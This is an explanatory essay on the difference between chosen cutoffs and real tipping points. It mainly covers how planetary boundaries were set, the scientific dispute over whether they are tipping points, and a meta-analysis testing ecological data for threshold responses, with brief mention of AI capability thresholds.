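# Chosen cutoffs and tipping points: planetary boundaries and AI capability thresholds

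## Two things that are called a threshold

A threshold is a point on a scale that people treat as the place where something important changes. Some thresholds are properties of the system itself. Ice melts when it warms past 0 °C, regardless of what anyone decides. Other thresholds are chosen by people. In a town with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, driving at 51 is illegal, although the car behaves almost the same at both speeds.

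The difference matters for two sets of published limits. Planetary boundaries are nine limits on human pressure on the Earth system, meaning the climate, oceans, land and living things taken together. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues proposed them in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009) and set the climate change boundary at 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The concentration was 423 ppm in 2025, according to PBScience's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) lists seven of the nine boundaries as breached.

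An AI capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Typical examples are the ability to give someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Developers set these levels in advance, based on the harms they fear, and then test new models to see how close they come.

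Each of these limits may sit where a system itself changes or where people decided to stop. Which kind it is partly determines what advance notice anyone can get before a system reaches it. Some tipping points, though not all, are preceded by slower recovery from small disturbances. A speed limit has no such warning sign, so a driver learns that 50 is near only by reading the speedometer.

### Scales, curves and limits

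The control variable is the measured quantity on which people place a limit, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide or a score on a capability test. A pressure-response curve plots the pressure on a system along the horizontal axis and the system's condition along the vertical axis, showing how much the system changes at each level of pressure. The curve may be straight or bent. If it has a jump or a sharp break, the system has a threshold response.

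"Tipping point" has a stricter meaning. It is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to another state. These feedbacks are self-reinforcing, so a change produces more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a squeal. They can give a system alternative stable states, meaning different conditions in which it can settle under the same outside pressure. They usually also bring hysteresis, meaning the system flips at a higher pressure than the one at which it flips back. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of water, which can stay liquid some way below 0 °C although ice melts at exactly 0 °C.

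A cutoff is a limit that people choose on a scale, whether or not the system changes there. A speed limit is an everyday example. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so going from 49 to 50 km/h adds about 4 per cent, as does going from 50 to 51, with no jump at 50. The limit is still sensible, because driving faster is more dangerous and drivers and police need a number that everybody knows. A town that cares more about injuries than journey times can choose 30 for the same cars on the same kind of road.

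People often set a cutoff short of the level they think is dangerous, and the gap they deliberately leave is called the safety margin. A system can therefore have both a tipping point and a cutoff, at different places on the same scale.

### One limit, three systems

Suppose a pressure that ranges from 0 to 10 acts on three systems, each of which works at 100 per cent when the pressure is zero. System A loses 10 points of function for every unit of pressure. System B follows a steep S-curve centred on 7: it loses almost nothing up to 5, half its function by 7 and nearly all of it by 9. System C keeps working well until the pressure reaches 7, then tips. Feedbacks reduce its function to 5 per cent and keep it there, even if the pressure later falls to zero. A regulator sets a limit of 4 for all three.

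| Function left (%) | Pressure 0 | Rises to 4 | Rises to 6 | Rises to 8 | Falls back to 4 | Falls back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| System B | 100 | 100 | 88 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| System C | 100 | 98 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For A, the limit is a pure cutoff, like the speed limit. Going from 3 to 4 reduces function by ten points, and so does going from 4 to 5. People choose both the limit and the loss they regard as dangerous, and these two choices set the margin. If they regard losing half the function as dangerous, danger begins at 5 and the limit of 4 leaves a margin of one unit. If they would accept losing 70 per cent, the margin is three units.

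For B, the limit is three units below the middle of a real feature of the system. Exceeding it by one unit means losing about two points, while exceeding it by four means losing most of what there was. But the damage lasts only as long as the pressure does, so a regulator who notices the mistake at 8 can still undo it.

For C, the limit of 4 is still a choice, since nothing happens at that pressure. Exceeding it does almost no harm until the pressure reaches the tipping point, three units higher, where the damage becomes permanent. A regulator who waits for visible damage will act too late, because the system still works at 95 per cent when the pressure is 6.

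The limit is 4 in all three cases, so nobody could tell from the number which system it protects. The systems' condition at that limit can also mislead, because A, which has no threshold, looks by far the worst, while B and C look nearly alike. To distinguish B from C by experiment, someone would have to push the pressure past 7 and then withdraw it, which would destroy C, the system the limit was meant to protect.

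The shape of the curve also determines how much people can disagree about where to set a limit. Suppose one person will accept a loss of only 10 points and another would accept 90. For system A, their limits are eight units of pressure apart, because A loses 10 points at a pressure of 1 and 90 points at 9. For B, their limits are about two units apart, and for C they are the same, because every loss in that range happens at 7. The steeper the response, the less people's values affect where they set the limit, whether or not the system can recover.

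### A steep response can still be reversible

Systems B and C both lose most of their function over a short stretch of the scale, and an observer who sees only the pressure rising could easily mistake one for the other. When the pressure is withdrawn, B returns along the same curve, but C does not. The Coastal Wiki, an online reference work on coastal science, makes the same distinction between a threshold-like response that stays continuous and one with alternative stable states. Abrams and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of a tipping point. They look for self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, and where one of these is weak or absent, they call the change an important transition but not a tipping point in the strict sense.

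Feedback has to be strong enough to produce a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues express its strength as a loop gain, g, where each change is g times the one before: Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t). When g is 0.5, a first change of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25, and the total settles at 2, double the first change. When g is above 1, each change is larger than the last, and the process continues without any further outside push until something else in the system stops it.

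Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, give a small model in which one equation can produce all three kinds of behaviour. In the version for a lake, x is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, which makes the water murky, and it changes over time as

dx/dt = a − bx + r·xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here a is the nutrient flowing in from outside (the pressure), b is the rate at which the lake removes it, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. The last term is the feedback. Recycling is weak while the water is clear and switches on around the nutrient level h, with p setting how abruptly. Alternative stable states can arise only if recycling, at its steepest, increases with the nutrient level faster than removal does, which is the loop gain condition in another form.

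If b and h are 1 and p is 2, the relation between inflow and murkiness depends only on the recycling, r. When r is 0, the murkiness equals the inflow, which gives a straight line like that of system A. When r is 1.5, there is still one curve, but part of it is very steep. Raising the inflow from 0.15 to 0.25 raises the murkiness from 0.22 to 1.0. If the inflow drops back to 0.15, the murkiness returns to 0.22, as it would in system B.

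When r reaches about 1.54, the curve folds over on itself. With r at 1.8, the clear lake flips to murky when the inflow passes roughly 0.154, and it stays murky until the inflow falls below about 0.094. When r is above 2, the lake has no recovery point. In system C, where r is 2.5, a lake that has flipped settles at a murkiness of 2 even with the inflow cut to zero, while a lake that never flipped would have a murkiness of 0.

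A fairly small change in one hidden quantity turns a steep response into a tipping point, although the two curves can look much the same while the pressure is rising. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) therefore treat alternative stable states as one part of a range of responses from smooth to discontinuous.

Real lakes differ in the same way. In many shallow lakes, Scheffer and colleagues report, water clarity hardly changes as nutrients build up, until the lake turns abruptly from clear to turbid and loses most of its underwater plants. The plants had kept the water clear, which helped them grow, and without them the water stays turbid. Clear water generally returns only at nutrient levels well below those at which the plants collapsed. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands made this switch in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and its vegetation followed a different path when phosphorus later fell. Deeper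 lakes may respond smoothly. A water authority that set one phosphorus limit for a deep lake and a shallow one would be in the same position as the regulator with the limit of 4.

A real tipping point is also less fixed than the 7 in the example, because its position depends on other conditions. Abrams and colleagues say the Amazon rainforest might stay stable with 50 per cent of it cleared under one combination of temperature, rainfall, fire and carbon dioxide, but collapse with only 20 per cent cleared under another. According to Scheffer and colleagues, a system under rising pressure can look unchanged while becoming less able to absorb disturbance, so that a storm or a disease outbreak tips it before the pressure reaches the critical level. A margin of three units on paper may therefore be much smaller in practice, which is the main reason to leave a margin where a tipping point is likely.

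Experts disagree about which class some systems belong in, including Arctic sea ice. Rockström and colleagues gave its abrupt retreat as an example of a threshold. PBScience illustrates the term "tipping point" with ice that melts, uncovers darker water and so melts faster. Abrams and colleagues accept the feedback but think that sea-ice loss may lack the threshold behaviour and the persistence. Their figures support this view: 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, which adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. If this is read as a loop gain that stays constant, 1 °C of warming would grow to between 1.4 and 2 °C and then stop.

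Some of the disagreement is only about words. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) uses a wider definition that allows tipping points to be gradual or reversible. The word "threshold" is used even more loosely. PBScience's glossary introduces the planetary boundaries as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone", although Rockström and colleagues had defined them in 2009 as "human-determined values".

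## How planetary boundaries are placed, and the dispute over tipping points

In their 2009 paper, Rockström and 28 colleagues called planetary boundaries "human-determined values", meaning numbers set at what people judge to be a safe distance from the danger. They gave numbers for seven of the nine boundaries, but not for chemical pollution or airborne particles. Critics later accused them of inventing tipping points. Whether that charge is fair depends on how they arrived at the numbers.

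### The procedure of 2009

Rockström and colleagues took as their reference state the Holocene, the period of about 10,000 years since the last ice age. The climate stayed fairly steady during that time, and people took up farming and built complex societies. Rockström and colleagues treated a global change as unacceptable if it risked pushing the planet out of the Holocene state.

Next they identified nine processes that keep the Earth in a Holocene-like condition. A process qualified only if people could trigger an abrupt or irreversible change in it within an "ethical time horizon", a period short enough to influence decisions today and long enough to protect many generations.

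Each process then needed a control variable that applied across the whole system, tracked the process reliably and had decent data behind it. No single kind of quantity meets these conditions for every process, so the variables measure different kinds of things. The extinction rate measures damage already done, surface seawater chemistry is a proxy for harm to shell-building animals, and the flow of phosphorus into the sea is a human pressure.

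The researchers then estimated a zone of uncertainty, the range of the control variable within which they thought the dangerous level lay. A zone is wide where scientists know little about the threshold, where other processes interfere, or where nobody knows how long the planet could stay past a limit before it changed. The researchers put the boundary at the cautious end of the zone, nearest to Holocene conditions.

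Each boundary's position also assumes that people are staying within all the others, which they are not. In *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*, a review of the framework's first fifteen years, Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024) note that damage to land, water and living things reduces how much climate pressure the Earth can safely take. The published numbers may therefore be too lenient.

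A box in the 2009 paper describes the value judgements involved in setting boundaries. Choosing which processes to include depends on what global change is considered unacceptable. The position of each boundary depends on how much risk "the global community" is willing to take, meaning how close it will go to the zone of uncertainty and how long it will stay past a boundary. It also depends on how well affected societies can cope, such as coastal communities facing sea-level rise. Choosing a time horizon is another value judgement.

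The choice of time horizon alone can greatly change where a boundary is placed. Too much phosphorus in the sea feeds algae, whose decay uses up oxygen, and in the distant past this may have left much of the ocean without any. Modelling suggests that an inflow 20 per cent above the natural rate could have caused this, if it lasted. Rockström and colleagues nevertheless put the boundary at ten times the natural rate, because the deep ocean takes about 10,000 years to respond. In their own model runs, a tenfold inflow that lasted 1,000 years raised the oxygen-free share of the ocean from 14 to 22 per cent. Protecting the ocean for the next 20,000 years would probably require a much lower limit.

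### Boundaries with and without a known threshold

The planetary boundaries framework divides its nine processes into two groups. Some have a known threshold on the scale of a continent or the whole planet, and their boundary marks the start of a safety margin. The main example is the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. For other processes, such as land use, freshwater use and the loss of species, nobody knows of a threshold on that scale. Forests, rivers and living things store carbon and regulate the flow of water and nutrients, so their decline can gradually weaken the whole system. It can also tip lakes or forests one at a time until the local collapses add up to a global problem, or make crossing a threshold elsewhere more likely, as when cleared forest leaves more carbon dioxide in the air.

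The table gives the numbers of 2009, with the baseline levels from the 2024 review.

| Control variable | Baseline | Boundary | Far end of zone | Thresholds, according to Rockström and colleagues in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) | 280 | 350 | 550 | Several, in parts of the climate system |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 3.44 | 2.75 | 2.41 | Likely |
| Ozone layer (Dobson units, a measure of its thickness) | 290 | 275.5 | 261 | Well established |
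| Phosphorus flowing into the sea (million tonnes a year) | 1.1 | 11 | about 100 | Highly probable, timing very uncertain |
| Nitrogen taken from the air for human use (million tonnes a year) | 0 | 35 | 49 | Unknown at global scale |
| Freshwater use (cubic kilometres a year) | 415 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Regional |
| Cropland (% of ice-free land) | 1 | 15 | 20 | Global unlikely, regional likely |
| Extinctions (per million species a year) | 1 | 10 | 100 | Local and regional likely |

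Even when a threshold is known, researchers still have to choose how large the safety margin should be. Aragonite, the form of calcium carbonate that corals and many shellfish build with, dissolves when its saturation level in seawater falls below 1, which is an unusually precise threshold. Rockström and colleagues put the boundary at 2.75, partly because the figure is a global average and cold polar water drops below 1 long before the average does, and partly to keep conditions adequate for most coral reefs. They call the chosen value subjective.

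### Carbon dioxide and extinctions

The climate boundary is 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, the lower end of an uncertain range. Over the past 65 million years, the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100, so the large ice sheets might eventually disappear at a level between 350 and 550 ppm. Two other considerations supported a low boundary. In the climate models of the time, doubling carbon dioxide caused about 3 °C of warming, but the models left out slow feedbacks such as shrinking ice sheets, which might raise the warming to about 6 °C. The ice sheets were also already losing mass in 2009, when carbon dioxide was at 387 ppm.

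Such estimates can change with the evidence. When Steffen and colleagues revised the framework in 2015, they lowered the upper end of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm because new research had made high concentrations look riskier. They left the boundary at 350 ppm, and Richardson and colleagues kept both numbers in the 2023 revision. The concentration reached 426 ppm in the 2026 assessment, according to *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), an article in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. That is 38 per cent of the way through the 2009 zone and 76 per cent of the way through the present one.

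The authors had no estimate of what extinction rate would be dangerous, so they started from the fossil record, in which between 0.1 and 1 species per million died out each year. They placed the boundary at 10 per million, ten times the top of that range. In a group of 10,000 species, roughly the number of birds, a natural rate of 1 per million means one extinction a century. The boundary allows one every ten years, and the far end of the zone of uncertainty is one a year. The authors estimated that the actual global rate had already reached or passed that far end.

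Rockström and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They wrote that there was not yet a scientific measure of what biodiversity does for the planet as a whole, so they used the extinction rate as an interim substitute. In their table of thresholds to avoid, they added that massive biodiversity loss is unacceptable on ethical grounds. That is a good reason to limit extinctions, but not a reason to set the boundary at 10 extinctions per million species per year rather than 5 or 20.

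If geologists found that the ice sheets had survived for long periods at 600 ppm, the climate boundary would have to move. It is much harder to name a finding that would move the extinction boundary. Both revisions kept it at 10 and tried other measures alongside it. The 2015 version added an index of how abundant species are compared with an undisturbed habitat. The 2023 version dropped the index, partly because it relied on experts' estimates of past abundance, and replaced it with the share of plant growth that people take for themselves. The boundary for that share is 10 per cent, and in 2023 the share was 30 per cent.

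### Ozone, and the count of breached boundaries

Ozone high in the atmosphere filters out ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. Over Antarctica in spring, these gases and polar clouds together removed almost all the ozone from the lower stratosphere. Rockström and colleagues describe the resulting hole as a textbook case of crossing a threshold, but they set their boundary at a 5 per cent loss of ozone outside the polar regions, because thinning there would harm far more people. They found no clear threshold for that thinning.

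In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting gases. By 2005 the concentration of these gases in the lower atmosphere had fallen 8 to 9 per cent from its peak, and ozone had stopped declining between 60° south and 60° north. In 2009 the authors wrote that the world seemed to have stayed within the ozone boundary, but in 2017 three of them wrote that it had crossed the boundary in the late 1980s and then come back. The accounts may differ because the 2009 text applies the 5 per cent limit to each latitude, which is easier to break than a limit on the global average. The 2024 review lists global averages of 283 Dobson units for 2009 and 284.6 for 2023, both on the safe side of the 275.5 boundary.

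On either account, the damage began to reverse once the pressure eased, as in systems A and B of the earlier example. The recovery has slowed, and ozone remains below its mid-20th-century level, according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth on the latest Planetary Health Check.

That assessment, which PIK published in September 2026, again found seven boundaries breached, with only ozone and airborne particles inside their limits. Climate, the living world, nutrient flows and synthetic chemicals are past the far end of the zone, in what is now called the high-risk zone. Land, freshwater and ocean acidification have crossed their boundaries but are not yet at high risk. Climate is in the high-risk group although carbon dioxide is still below 450 ppm, because the boundary has a second control variable,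 the extra heat that human activity traps. The high-risk line for this extra heat is 1.5 watts per square metre, and the 2023 revision put the actual figure at 2.91.

Crossing a boundary does not bring immediate catastrophe, but the risk of large and sometimes irreversible change grows the further and longer the boundary is exceeded. Miljö & Utveckling includes this point from the report, though headlines often omit it.

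The number of breached boundaries has grown from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. Part of that growth comes from changes in what is measured. The 2009 assessment measured land use by cropland, which covered 11.7 per cent of ice-free land against a limit of 15. The 2015 assessment instead used the forest that remains, which stood at 62 per cent of its original area against a minimum of 75, so the land boundary was counted as breached. Freshwater was added in 2023 after a similar change. The earlier measure was yearly water use, which had stood at 2,600 cubic kilometres against a limit of 4,000. The new one was the share of land where water conditions have left their pre-industrial range. For rivers and lakes, that share was 18.2 per cent against a limit of 10.2.

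Synthetic chemicals had no numerical limit until the 2023 version set the limit at zero, meaning no release of chemicals without adequate safety testing. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* (2025) reported the remaining addition, ocean acidification, as a first-time breach. It is the only one of the four additions that had kept the same control variable through the 2009, 2015 and 2023 versions.

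The measures changed because forests regulate the climate more directly than cropland does, and a world total of water use misses the soil moisture that plants depend on. Pressures on the planet also rose, with trapped heat going from 1.6 to 2.91 watts per square metre between the first version and the third. Still, the increase from three crossed boundaries to seven is not a clean measure of how fast the planet's condition has worsened.

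### The dispute over tipping points

The argument about tipping points began in 2012, when Blomqvist and colleagues published a critique for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, to coincide with the United Nations' Rio+20 conference. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen wrote in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) that the critique was full of errors and misrepresented boundaries as tipping points.

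Brook and colleagues followed in 2013 with an article in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* on whether life on land could tip as a whole. Brook and Bradshaw summarised the argument for general readers in *Worrying about global tipping points distracts from real planetary threats*. Local ecosystems such as lakes, forests and grasslands do tip. A worldwide tipping point might follow if they all responded alike to a uniform pressure, or if strong connections between continents carried a collapse from one to the next. Brook thinks neither condition is likely to hold. Ecosystems in different places respond differently to the same pressure, and oceans and mountains keep most organisms where they are. One region's collapse can release greenhouse gases that affect the others, but this effect is weak compared with burning fossil fuels and clearing forest.

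Suppose 100 regions each hold an ecosystem that collapses suddenly at some pressure between 0 and 10. If all of them collapse at 7, the world has a tipping point at 7. If their collapse points are instead spread evenly along the scale, ten more collapse with each extra unit of pressure. The global curve is then almost a straight line, like system A's, even though every ecosystem has a tipping point.

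Brook concluded that it may be impossible to define a critical level of species loss or land clearance scientifically. He also worried that people may grow complacent if they believe a global tipping point has not been reached, or give up if they believe it has. As much as four-fifths of the living world has already gone through local shifts that people caused, and these need attention whether or not the planet as a whole can tip.

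Hughes and colleagues replied in the same journal that year. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen recount three points from the reply: the framework had never included a planetary tipping point for living things, many ecosystems do have alternative stable states, and some new research suggested that a planetary tipping point might exist after all. The first and third points are compatible only if the boundary does not depend on whether the tipping point exists, and this became the main defence of the framework.

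The sharpest criticism came from Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, whose subtitle calls the science implausible and the policies pernicious. They described the extinction boundary as a "purported tipping point" at ten times the natural rate and argued that an extinction rate could hardly trigger one. The rate has no definite value until someone chooses a period to average over. Even a ten-year average would have jumped when Polynesian settlers wiped out many of Hawaii's native species some 1,500 years ago, and they saw no reason why such losses should cause a global collapse that is visible only now. They also saw no reason why a collapse should depend on how fast species are lost rather than how many.

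They objected on policy grounds that a "safe operating space" encourages people to think that damage inside it does not matter. They also thought talk of tipping points had done harm in European forestry, where advisers who wanted to keep forests from reaching a tipping point in timber supply recommended thinning and planting hardier trees. These measures endanger old-growth forest and the many species that live in it.

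Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in November 2017, when the article was already online. They pointed out that the framework assumes no global threshold for most of the nine processes, including biodiversity, and that the 2015 revision had explicitly stated that a boundary is not a tipping point. Even where a threshold exists, they do not place the boundary on it. They wrote that whether ecosystems show threshold responses at all is "immaterial" to the framework. They also objected that Montoya and colleagues had relied on a talk by Rockström instead of the published papers.

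The reply is right about the definition. The 2009 paper separates boundaries from thresholds and lists processes that have no known global threshold. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that each boundary has its own threshold just beyond it. The paper introduces the boundaries as applying to processes "associated with dangerous thresholds", and its abstract explains the danger of crossing a boundary by the risk of abrupt change. The paper also states that all nine processes need boundaries to reduce the risk of crossing critical thresholds, and its main table has a column for the threshold avoided or influenced, with an entry in every row. The intended point was that land clearance or species loss could contribute to crossing thresholds elsewhere.

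The 2024 review states more bluntly that boundaries "are not synonyms for thresholds or tipping points". It says that thresholds inform some boundaries, such as the one for climate, while others, such as those for land and freshwater, are based on gradually rising risk.

### What fixes a boundary with no threshold behind it

This answer is open to a harder objection, which Montoya and colleagues had already made. They took the 2015 statement that some processes have no single global threshold as an admission that the numbers are arbitrary. If harm grows smoothly, a boundary could just as well be set somewhere else.

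Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in part by pointing to the targets their critics preferred. Montoya and colleagues had praised the Convention on Biological Diversity for aiming to protect 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the ocean, and these numbers are not based on thresholds either. This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it does not address the critics' other complaint, that the boundary is too vague to use. A government can measure how much of its land it protects far more confidently than it can measure the global extinction rate.

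The objection is much stronger against the extinction boundary than against the climate boundary, although the two look alike in a table. Evidence about ice sheets, warming and sea level at different carbon dioxide concentrations helps justify a climate boundary, much as knowing roughly how injuries rise with speed helps a town justify its speed limit. There is almost no comparable evidence for extinctions. Nobody has a curve that relates the global extinction rate to the condition of the planet, and the Hawaiian case is a reason to doubt that a simple one exists.

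The planetary boundaries framework uses the Holocene as its reference point, because the aim is to keep the Earth in a state like the one in which societies developed. The climate boundary is 25 per cent above its baseline, the ozone boundary 5 per cent below, the new boundary for rivers and lakes about 9 per cent above, and the boundaries for extinctions and ocean phosphorus ten times the baseline. These distances need not match, because a tenfold rise in one quantity can do less harm than a small fall in another. But the Holocene does not determine the distances, so each must rest on evidence about harm or a choice about risk. Synthetic chemicals have no Holocene baseline, since they did not exist then.

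In their 2024 review, Rockström and colleagues write that boundaries are set "purely on biophysical grounds", without regard to human needs, demands or what is feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the box of value judgements in the 2009 paper. They most likely mean only that the expense of keeping to a limit is no reason to relax it. The boundaries still depend on judgement about risk, because the same review bases their values on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should leave a margin when they do not know where the danger lies. Somebody more willing to take risks could accept all the science behind the carbon dioxide zone of 350 to 450 ppm and set the boundary at 400, and no measurement could prove that choice wrong.

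The dispute over tipping points therefore affects who should choose the limit. If there were a sharp threshold at 450 ppm, people's values would have little influence on the limit, as in system C. If the curve is smooth, values matter a great deal, and expertise about the curve gives nobody special authority over how much harm is acceptable. The 2009 paper assigns the choice of risk to "the global community", but its 29 authors made the choice themselves when they took the cautious end of every zone. They acknowledged this and called their numbers rough first estimates.

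The scientists who proposed planetary boundaries described another way of choosing a limit in their account of the 2 °C limit on global warming, which governments were then moving towards. That limit combined projected damage, value judgements about which damage was acceptable, and a political sense of what was realistic. The scientists preferred their own climate boundary because it was based on what was needed to avoid crossing thresholds in the climate system. But the 2 °C approach has the advantage that the people who must keep the limit help choose it. A note in the 2009 table describes the position of the ozone boundary as "implicitly agreed and respected". Governments had in effect accepted that limit by signing a treaty, although the scientists had found no clear threshold outside the polar regions.

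A more recent approach makes one of the value judgements explicit. The 2024 review describes a set of "safe and just" boundaries, which add a second test, that people should suffer no significant harm from the change. For living things, freshwater and phosphorus, the two tests gave the same limits. For climate, the safe limit is 1.5 °C of warming, but considering harm to people lowers the just limit to 1 °C, with no change in the physics. The just limit is also stricter for nitrogen and airborne particles. Somebody still has to decide what counts as significant harm, but critics can see the criterion and dispute it.

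The review also reports objections from political scientists that scientific uncertainty makes it hard for governments to agree on the numbers, and that enforcing them would require states to give some powers to a global body, which is likely to cause conflict. So far governments have mostly set their own limits. The Paris Agreement sets goals for temperature instead of carbon dioxide concentration, and the biodiversity convention uses the area of land and sea under protection.

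## What ecological data show about threshold responses

Whether ecosystems show threshold responses matters a good deal to anyone choosing a limit, although Rockström, Richardson and Steffen called it immaterial to their framework. If most ecosystems respond smoothly, like system A in the earlier example, most environmental limits are of the speed-limit kind, and the numbers depend mainly on how much loss people will accept.

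In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand, a plankton ecologist at the University of Oldenburg, and eight colleagues searched published field data for thresholds. Two of them, Ian Donohue and Jose Montoya, had co-written the 2018 critique of the extinction boundary. In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, Hillebrand traces the idea to conversations some twenty years earlier. He and his colleagues were seeing mostly gradual responses in their experiments, yet environmental policy relied on fixed thresholds.

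### From 979 papers to 36 datasets

The team used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies on one question. A search in September 2016 returned 979 papers, of which 162 met the criteria. The team then excluded most of these because they did not record how strong the pressure was, had fewer than 35 results, overlapped with a better dataset or had no data available, which left 24 meta-analyses. Some covered several pressures or kinds of response, so the team divided them into 36 cases, with 4,601 results in all.

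Every result comes from a field experiment or field observations. The pressures include warming, fertiliser, fishing, land clearance and the loss of species. The responses are processes in whole communities, such as plant growth, feeding or the release of gases from soil. The team excluded results for single species. It also excluded changes in the number of species, because other researchers had argued that the usual way of comparing such numbers was biased.

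Each result compares a place under pressure with an undisturbed control and expresses the difference as a log response ratio:

LRR = ln(value under pressure ÷ value in the control)

A ratio of 0 means no change, −0.69 means the value halved, and +0.69 means it doubled. Each case has a plot of these ratios against the strength of the pressure. Each point is a different place at one level of pressure, and together the points stand in for the history of one place as pressure rises. This substitution makes a very large dataset possible, but it is also the study's main weakness, because different places may have their thresholds at different pressures.

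### Three tests

The team first asked whether the response depends on the pressure at all. Their measure is an averaged Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) ln[P(y|x) ÷ P(y)]

Here x is the pressure and y the response. P(y) is the distribution of responses in the whole dataset, and P(y|x) is their distribution at pressure x. If pressure makes no difference, the two distributions are the same at every pressure and D is 0. Suppose half the results come from weak pressure and half from strong pressure, and large losses make up 10 per cent of the weak-pressure results and 90 per cent of the strong-pressure ones. Large losses then make up half of the dataset, and D is 0.37. A high D shows only that pressure has an effect, so systems A, B and C would all produce a high D.

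A second measure, the quantile ratio, tracks the spread of the responses:

Q = W₉₉ ÷ W₁

W is the width of the band that holds the middle 90 per cent of responses at a given pressure. W₉₉ is close to the greatest width along the scale, and W₁ is close to the smallest. At low pressure, no system has crossed its threshold, so all respond weakly and the band is narrow. At higher pressure, only some systems have crossed, so the band stretches from slight change to collapse. A high Q shows that the width changes, but not where or in which direction, so the researchers also had to look at the plots.

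Hartigan's dip test looks for two separate clusters of responses, which alternative stable states should produce. It measures how far the data are from the nearest distribution with a single peak:

d = min over G of max over y of |F(y) − G(y)|

F(y) is the share of results at or below y, and G is any single-peaked distribution. If half the results lie near 0 and half near −2, F rises in two steps with a flat stretch between them. No G fits that shape closely, so d is large.

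The team tested how easily chance could produce a given D or Q by shuffling the pressure values among the results 10,000 times, which breaks any link between pressure and response. If only 200 of the shuffled datasets have a D at least as high as the real one, chance would produce such a value about 2 per cent of the time. The dip test doesn't use the pressure values, so its probabilities come from simulated data.

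### Results

| Test | Question | Significant cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (D) | Does the response change with pressure? | 23 |
| Quantile ratio (Q) | Does the spread of responses change along the scale? | 8 |
| Dip test (d) | Do the responses form two clusters? | 0 |

In about 15 cases, the response changed with pressure while its spread stayed much the same. For instance, plots that had lost more species produced less plant mass, but no new kind of response appeared at any level of loss. Fertilised vegetation, soils with altered rainfall and prey that had lost their predators also changed gradually. In 12 cases, including the effects of invasive species in fresh water, neither D nor Q was significant.

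Only three of the eight cases with a changing spread fit a threshold: the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals, and fertiliser on microbial respiration. In two of the others the spread narrowed as pressure rose, and in three it widened only at the very highest pressure. If the spread never changed in any of the 36 cases, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would still flag about two. Chance would not explain all eight, but the three that fit a threshold are weak evidence that thresholds are general. The dip test was far from significant in every case.

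The team then combined all the cases on a common pressure scale from −1 to 1, with the median at 0. Both D and Q were now highly significant, but the spread widened only above 0.5, in the top 3.5 per cent of the pressures applied. Hillebrand's team compares this to hitting a system with a sledgehammer, because a huge impact transforms almost anything.

The pooled data also include large responses to slight pressures. The typical result was a 1.5-fold to twofold rise or fall, but even at the lowest pressures the middle 90 per cent of results covered more than a fivefold range. The team concludes that a "safe operating space", the zone inside a set of limits, probably cannot be defined from data, because ecosystems can respond strongly to pressures well within it. Some of the spread in results must be ordinary variation, however, since undisturbed plots also differ from each other.

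### Why the tests can miss a real threshold

Referees of the paper's first version objected that a lack of evidence for thresholds is not evidence that they are absent, and they questioned how sensitive the methods were. The team ran simulations to address the question of sensitivity, and the results strengthened the first objection.

Julian Merder and Jan Freund created artificial datasets with nine patterns, four without thresholds and five with thresholds. In one pattern, every system had its threshold at the same pressure. In others, the thresholds lay at different pressures, or some systems had no threshold and responded gradually. They added increasing amounts of random noise and ran 1,000 datasets at each noise level.

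Without noise, the three tests together identified four of the five threshold patterns perfectly. In the other pattern, both the position of the threshold and the size of the response varied, so the two clusters merged and the dip test failed. With moderate noise, the dip test lost its power completely. The quantile ratio also weakened quickly, except where all systems shared one threshold, which the team considers unlikely in nature. Only D stayed reliable, but it cannot distinguish a threshold from a slope.

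According to the paper's main text, the quantile ratio finds thresholds reliably only in nearly ideal data, but according to its methods section, D and Q detect them with high reliability as long as the noise is less than half the size of the underlying pattern. How much the 36 results matter depends on which description fits the real data. A fivefold range of responses at the lowest pressures suggests that real field data are noisy.

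Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 36 cases really contain thresholds and that a test raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. If the test detects 90 per cent of real thresholds, it should flag about 12 cases. If it detects only 20 per cent, it should flag between three and four, compared with about two if no case contained a threshold. Finding only three apparent thresholds would therefore be strong evidence against a third of the cases having them if the test detects 90 per cent of thresholds, but almost no evidence if it detects 20 per cent.

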